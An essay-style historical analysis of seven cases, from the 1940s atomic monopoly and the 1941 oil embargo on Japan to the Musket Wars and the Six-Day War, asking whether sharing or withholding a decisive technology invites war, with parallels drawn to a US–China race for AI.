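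The analysts put too much faith in American efforts to withhold uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. In early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made only three to five tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, but the analysts decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore and kept their estimate. American officials could make a similar mistake today if they judged China's progress in AI by the number of chips it can legally buy.

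This mistake may have helped to keep the peace, since an attack would have seemed more urgent if the analysts had believed the informant. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether the expected delay was decisive. Events after 1949 suggest that it wasn't the only reason the United States held back. By 1950 the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, yet Truman did not attack. Most likely, the cost and the moral objections were enough to prevent a war, and the belief that there was plenty of time kept the government from preparing for one.

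The American nuclear monopoly seems to have made Stalin somewhat more careful. Bas and Coe note that he avoided pushing the United States towards war before he had the bomb, and that he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, after he had it. But he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet test. His decision on Korea also followed the communist victory in China and the departure of most American troops from South Korea, so the bomb may not have been the deciding factor. When the United States refused to share the bomb, Stalin built his own rather than attack, which suggests that a country that has fallen behind is less dangerous if it expects to catch up.

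### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan attacked after the United States cut off its oil. Japan had been fighting China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's money in the United States. American officials then released none of that money to pay for oil, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies stopped selling Japan oil too.

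Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years, or less if its navy went to war. It could leave China, as the United States demanded, wait until its fleet ran out of fuel, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while its ships could still sail. Japan's leaders chose the oilfields and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December to stop the American fleet from interfering.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all the oil. Some think he wanted to let a little through and use the threat of a complete embargo as leverage, but that officials, including Dean Acheson, applied the freeze so strictly that no oil was sold. If this account is right, the embargo that led to war resulted partly from how officials administered the freeze. Others think Roosevelt knew what was happening and approved.

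The political scientist Dale Copeland gives the best-known account of the embargo on Japan as a cause of war. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that trade encourages peace only while a country expects it to continue. A country that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may fight to secure its own supply. In his account, Japan's leaders feared a long economic and military decline, and the embargo convinced them that the decline was about to begin. They also worried about the Soviet Union, which was growing stronger on their northern border.

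Japan had another reason not to wait. Congress had approved an enormous expansion of the US Navy in 1940. Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as America's in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to about 30% by 1944. Even if Japan had had plenty of oil, an admiral who thought war with the United States was inevitable would have preferred to fight in 1941.

Copeland's critics object that Japan brought the embargo on itself by invading its neighbours, and could have ended it by withdrawing. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) puts more weight on politics inside Japan, where the army and navy supported each other's plans for expansion and neither could safely back down. Copeland explains the timing of the attack well, but he is less convincing on why Japan had put itself in a position where it had to retreat or fight to get oil.

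Chip controls threaten China much less directly than the oil embargo threatened Japan. Japan's existing ships and aircraft would have stopped moving without oil, at a roughly predictable time, while China's armed forces can keep using the weapons and computers they have even if they get no new American chips. Japan could also pump oil from the fields it captured, but captured chip factories in Taiwan would be of little use to China. The balance between the two navies is a closer parallel to the AI race, because it gave Japan a reason to fear the future even without the embargo.

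### Soviet nuclear help to China

Countries with a technological lead have sometimes shared even nuclear weapons technology. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and the information needed to make one. Soviet engineers were also helping China mine uranium and build plants to make bomb material, including a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The two countries were allies, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Mao Zedong's political support.

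Khrushchev soon had doubts about helping China build nuclear weapons. Mao talked calmly about how many Chinese would survive a nuclear war, and in 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, which could have drawn the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China it would not deliver the sample bomb, citing its talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. The following summer it called home about 1,400 experts, only some of whom worked on nuclear projects.

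China finished the bomb alone and tested it on 16 October 1964. It had named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. Historians dispute how much the earlier Soviet help mattered. Chinese accounts tend to emphasise self-reliance, but the uranium in the first bomb came from the Lanzhou plant, which the Soviets had helped build. After Khrushchev withheld the sample bomb and recalled his engineers, China still had the plant and what its own engineers had learned.

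In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of soldiers died, perhaps many more. Both countries had nuclear weapons by then, though China had far fewer. Soviet officials later hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. It is still unclear whether they meant it or only wanted to frighten Beijing into talks, which began that autumn.

The Soviet Union had therefore helped arm a country it later fought. But nuclear aid didn't cause the fighting, which grew out of a border dispute and years of ideological hostility. The case is also a poor test of whether sharing can reassure a rival, because China was an ally when the help began. It does suggest that stopping aid halfway is a bad choice, because China kept enough of the technology to become dangerous and resented the Soviet Union for withholding the rest.

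### The American debate about striking China

The United States considered stopping China from completing its bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help limit China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage and the use of agents from Taiwan.

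In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities because he thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and the risk of war. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, but they were willing to reconsider if the United States was already fighting China for other reasons. China tested its first nuclear bomb a month later.

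Accounts differ on how close Kennedy came to ordering an attack. Some historians think he was serious about joint action with the Soviet Union, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later played this down. A strike could easily have failed. American analysts expected China's bomb to use plutonium and were surprised that it used enriched uranium. Bombing the site where they thought China made plutonium would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou untouched.

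The United States was far better placed to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 than it had been to attack the Soviet program in the 1940s. It had thousands of nuclear weapons and satellite photographs of Chinese nuclear sites, and China had no bomb to retaliate with. The main argument against attacking, which prevailed, was that the bomb would not make China powerful enough to be worth a war. A government that expected its rival to get superintelligence might not accept that argument.

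### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the "Star Wars" programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union feared that the United States would use such a system together with a first strike, since even an imperfect defence might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan said he had no such intention and that the United States would share the technology once it worked.

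When Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met at Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing to eliminate huge numbers of nuclear weapons. Reagan repeated his offer to share missile defences, but Gorbachev didn't believe it. He replied that the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or machinery for dairies, and that giving away missile defences would set off a second American revolution. He wanted the Americans to confine their missile-defence work to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home without a deal.

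Reagan seems to have been sincere in offering to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt the offer. The CoCom embargo was still in force. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, probably decades before the system was ready, and many American officials disliked the idea of sharing it. Soviet engineers who received the full design might also have learned how to defeat the system, which would have given a later president a good excuse to break the promise.

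Reagan's offer to share missile defence changed little, and there was no war. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on missile defence as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. Some historians credit Reagan's programme with forcing Soviet concessions. Others think it delayed an agreement, and that Gorbachev dropped the demand because his scientists told him they could overcome the defences cheaply. If those scientists were right, the Soviet Union did not need to trust Reagan's offer, because its missiles would still get through.

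Gorbachev's reply about dairy machinery is the most useful part of this story for AI. A president who promises to share superintelligence later, while refusing to sell China last year's chips, will probably get a similar reply. Delivering something modest first would not prove the larger promise sincere, but it would remove the most obvious reason to dismiss it.

### The Musket Wars in New Zealand

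In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships often stopped on New Zealand's northern coast. Māori tribes there, such as Ngāpuhi, bought muskets from them before tribes further south could. The northern tribes then raided their southern neighbours, killing or enslaving many of them. The fighting continued for almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter.

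Bas and Coe explain the wars as an attempt to use a lead in muskets before it disappeared. European ships were sure to find other harbours, and the southern tribes would then have muskets too. In the meantime, a tribe with muskets could win with few losses because it could kill its enemies from a distance. No southern tribe could have credibly promised to refuse guns that might save its people.

This account rests more on the pattern of events than on what the chiefs said they were doing. Angela Ballara's *Taua* (2003) argues that the wars grew out of older quarrels and obligations of revenge, and that muskets mattered less than the name "Musket Wars" suggests. Potatoes introduced by Europeans also mattered because they could feed war parties on long journeys. Raiders could make captives produce goods to trade for more muskets, so raids could supply the weapons for further raids whether or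 not anyone worried about the future.

The fighting died down in the 1830s, after muskets had spread to most of the country. That fits the idea that equal access to a weapon makes war less attractive, though the tribes were also exhausted and Christianity was spreading at the same time. The European traders hadn't intended to favour anyone, but they sold to the people they met, which gave some tribes a deadly advantage over others.

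### The nuclear motive in the Six-Day War

Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967 and defeated it, along with Syria and Jordan, within six days. Most histories explain the war without mentioning nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops near Syria. Egypt responded by sending its army into the Sinai and closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel decided to fight before its enemies were ready.

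Some historians now add Israel's nuclear programme to this account. Israel was close to a bomb, partly because France had helped with its reactor at Dimona, and Egypt's own programme was far behind. Bas and Coe cite Shlomo Aronson, who argues that Israel took the Egyptian troop movements as preparation for an attack on the programme. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez go further and claim that the Soviet Union was determined to stop the Israeli bomb, sent aircraft to photograph nuclear sites and deliberately provoked the crisis.

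If Aronson is right, the war shows how a weaker state's fear can make a stronger state afraid too. On this account, Egypt had reason to attack before Israel got the bomb, and Israel knew this and struck first. The war would also be a historical example of the early war that Bas and Coe's model allows, fought before either side has the new weapon. After the war, Israel had a nuclear monopoly but did not attack Egypt to preserve it, probably because Egypt was nearly bankrupt and had little chance of building a bomb soon.

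Other historians reject much of this, and Bas and Coe don't try to settle the argument. Egyptian aircraft did fly over Dimona in May 1967, alarming the Israeli government. But Israel had also lost the use of an important shipping route and faced a large army on its border, so it might well have attacked even if Dimona had never existed.

### Seven cases and five positions

These cases do not point to one policy. The table gives the position that each fits best, though some of the choices are debatable.

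| Case | What the leader did | War? | Position it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Kept the bomb and offered to give it up on terms Moscow rejected | No | Sharing invites war and a lead deters it |
| Oil embargo, 1941 | Cut off Japan's oil | Yes | Withholding invites attack |
| Soviet help to China, 1957–60 | Shared nuclear technology, then stopped | Border fighting in 1969 | Sharing invites war and a lead deters it |
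| China's bomb, 1963–64 | Considered an attack and decided against it | No | None |
| Missile defence, 1983–86 | Promised to share later | No | Nuclear weapons deter war either way |
| Musket Wars | Attacked before others got muskets | Yes | None |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Went on with its nuclear programme and attacked first | Yes | Withholding invites attack, if the nuclear motive was real |

The argument for keeping a lead fits two of the seven cases, but neither very well. Stalin may have avoided war in the 1940s because his country was exhausted, and the fighting in 1969 had little to do with Soviet nuclear aid. The argument that withholding invites attack clearly fits one case, and fits a second only if Aronson's account of the Six-Day War is correct. The argument from nuclear deterrence fits one case. None of the seven shows that sharing kept the peace between rivals, or that a leader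 kept its lead while reassuring the other side.

Those two zeros are weak evidence against either policy because leaders have rarely shared an important weapon with a rival. The Baruch Plan and Reagan's offer, both attempts at reassurance, show that a rival may not believe a guarantee or accept its terms. Neither shows what would happen if a rival believed the guarantee and accepted the terms.

These cases are also famous, and wars are easier to remember than embargoes that led to nothing. Suppose leaders withheld an important technology 100 times and war followed twice. If historians remembered both wars but only one in ten of the peaceful cases, they would know of about 12 cases and think withholding led to war 17% of the time instead of 2%. The seven cases also aren't fully independent, since Soviet help to China produced much of the programme that the United States later considered bombing.

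The biggest difference between these cases and the present is that the United States and China can already destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Of the seven cases, only the dispute over missile defence began between two countries that could do the same. The Māori tribes had no nuclear weapons, nor did Japan or the United States in 1941, and neither Israel nor Egypt had a nuclear force it could rely on in 1967. In the 1940s only one side had the bomb, and in 1964 China was just about to get it.
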